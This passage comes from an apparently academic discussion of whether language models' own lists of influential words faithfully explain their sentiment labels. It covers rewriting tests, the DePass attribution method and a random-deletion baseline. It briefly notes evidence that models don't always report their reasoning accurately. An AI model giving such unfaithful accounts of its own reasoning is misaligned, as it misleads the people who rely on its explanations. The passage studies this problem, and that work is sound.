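| Parallel | 69 | 83 | 46 | 70 |
| Sequential | 65 | 85 | 46 | 69 |

The edited reviews helped in each of these cases, but only by one to seven reviews in a hundred. On short Amazon reviews, the sequential method was never better than direct prompting and was sometimes worse. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference, because the printed prompt for the parallel method includes an instruction not to choose stop words and the one for direct prompting doesn't.

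This test measures how easily rewriting certain words reverses a review's sentiment, which isn't quite the same as measuring which words the model relied on. In "the plot is dull", replacing "is" with "isn't" reverses the sentiment, so "is" would count as decisive. Without a random-word baseline, it's hard to tell how good 69% is. The replacements are also meant to change the review's meaning, whereas an attack has to preserve it.

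A language model's own list of influential words may be plausible without being faithful. For a hostile review, the model can list "dull" because any reader would, whether or not the word affected its answer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that direct prompting ignores how the model works internally, and they cite evidence that models don't always report their reasoning accurately. Their score can't detect this problem, because rewriting an obviously negative word would change the label that almost any competent classifier assigns.

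*DePass* (2025) applies the standard tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, to open language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and reports that its own attributions beat the other methods on both. But it computes them by breaking down the calculations inside the network, so someone who can only call an API can't get them.

A tester who can only call an API can still check a model's own list of five influential words. They delete those words and see whether the label changes, then do the same with five random words. This takes two extra calls per text, and a few hundred texts would show whether deleting the listed words changes the label more often than deleting random ones.
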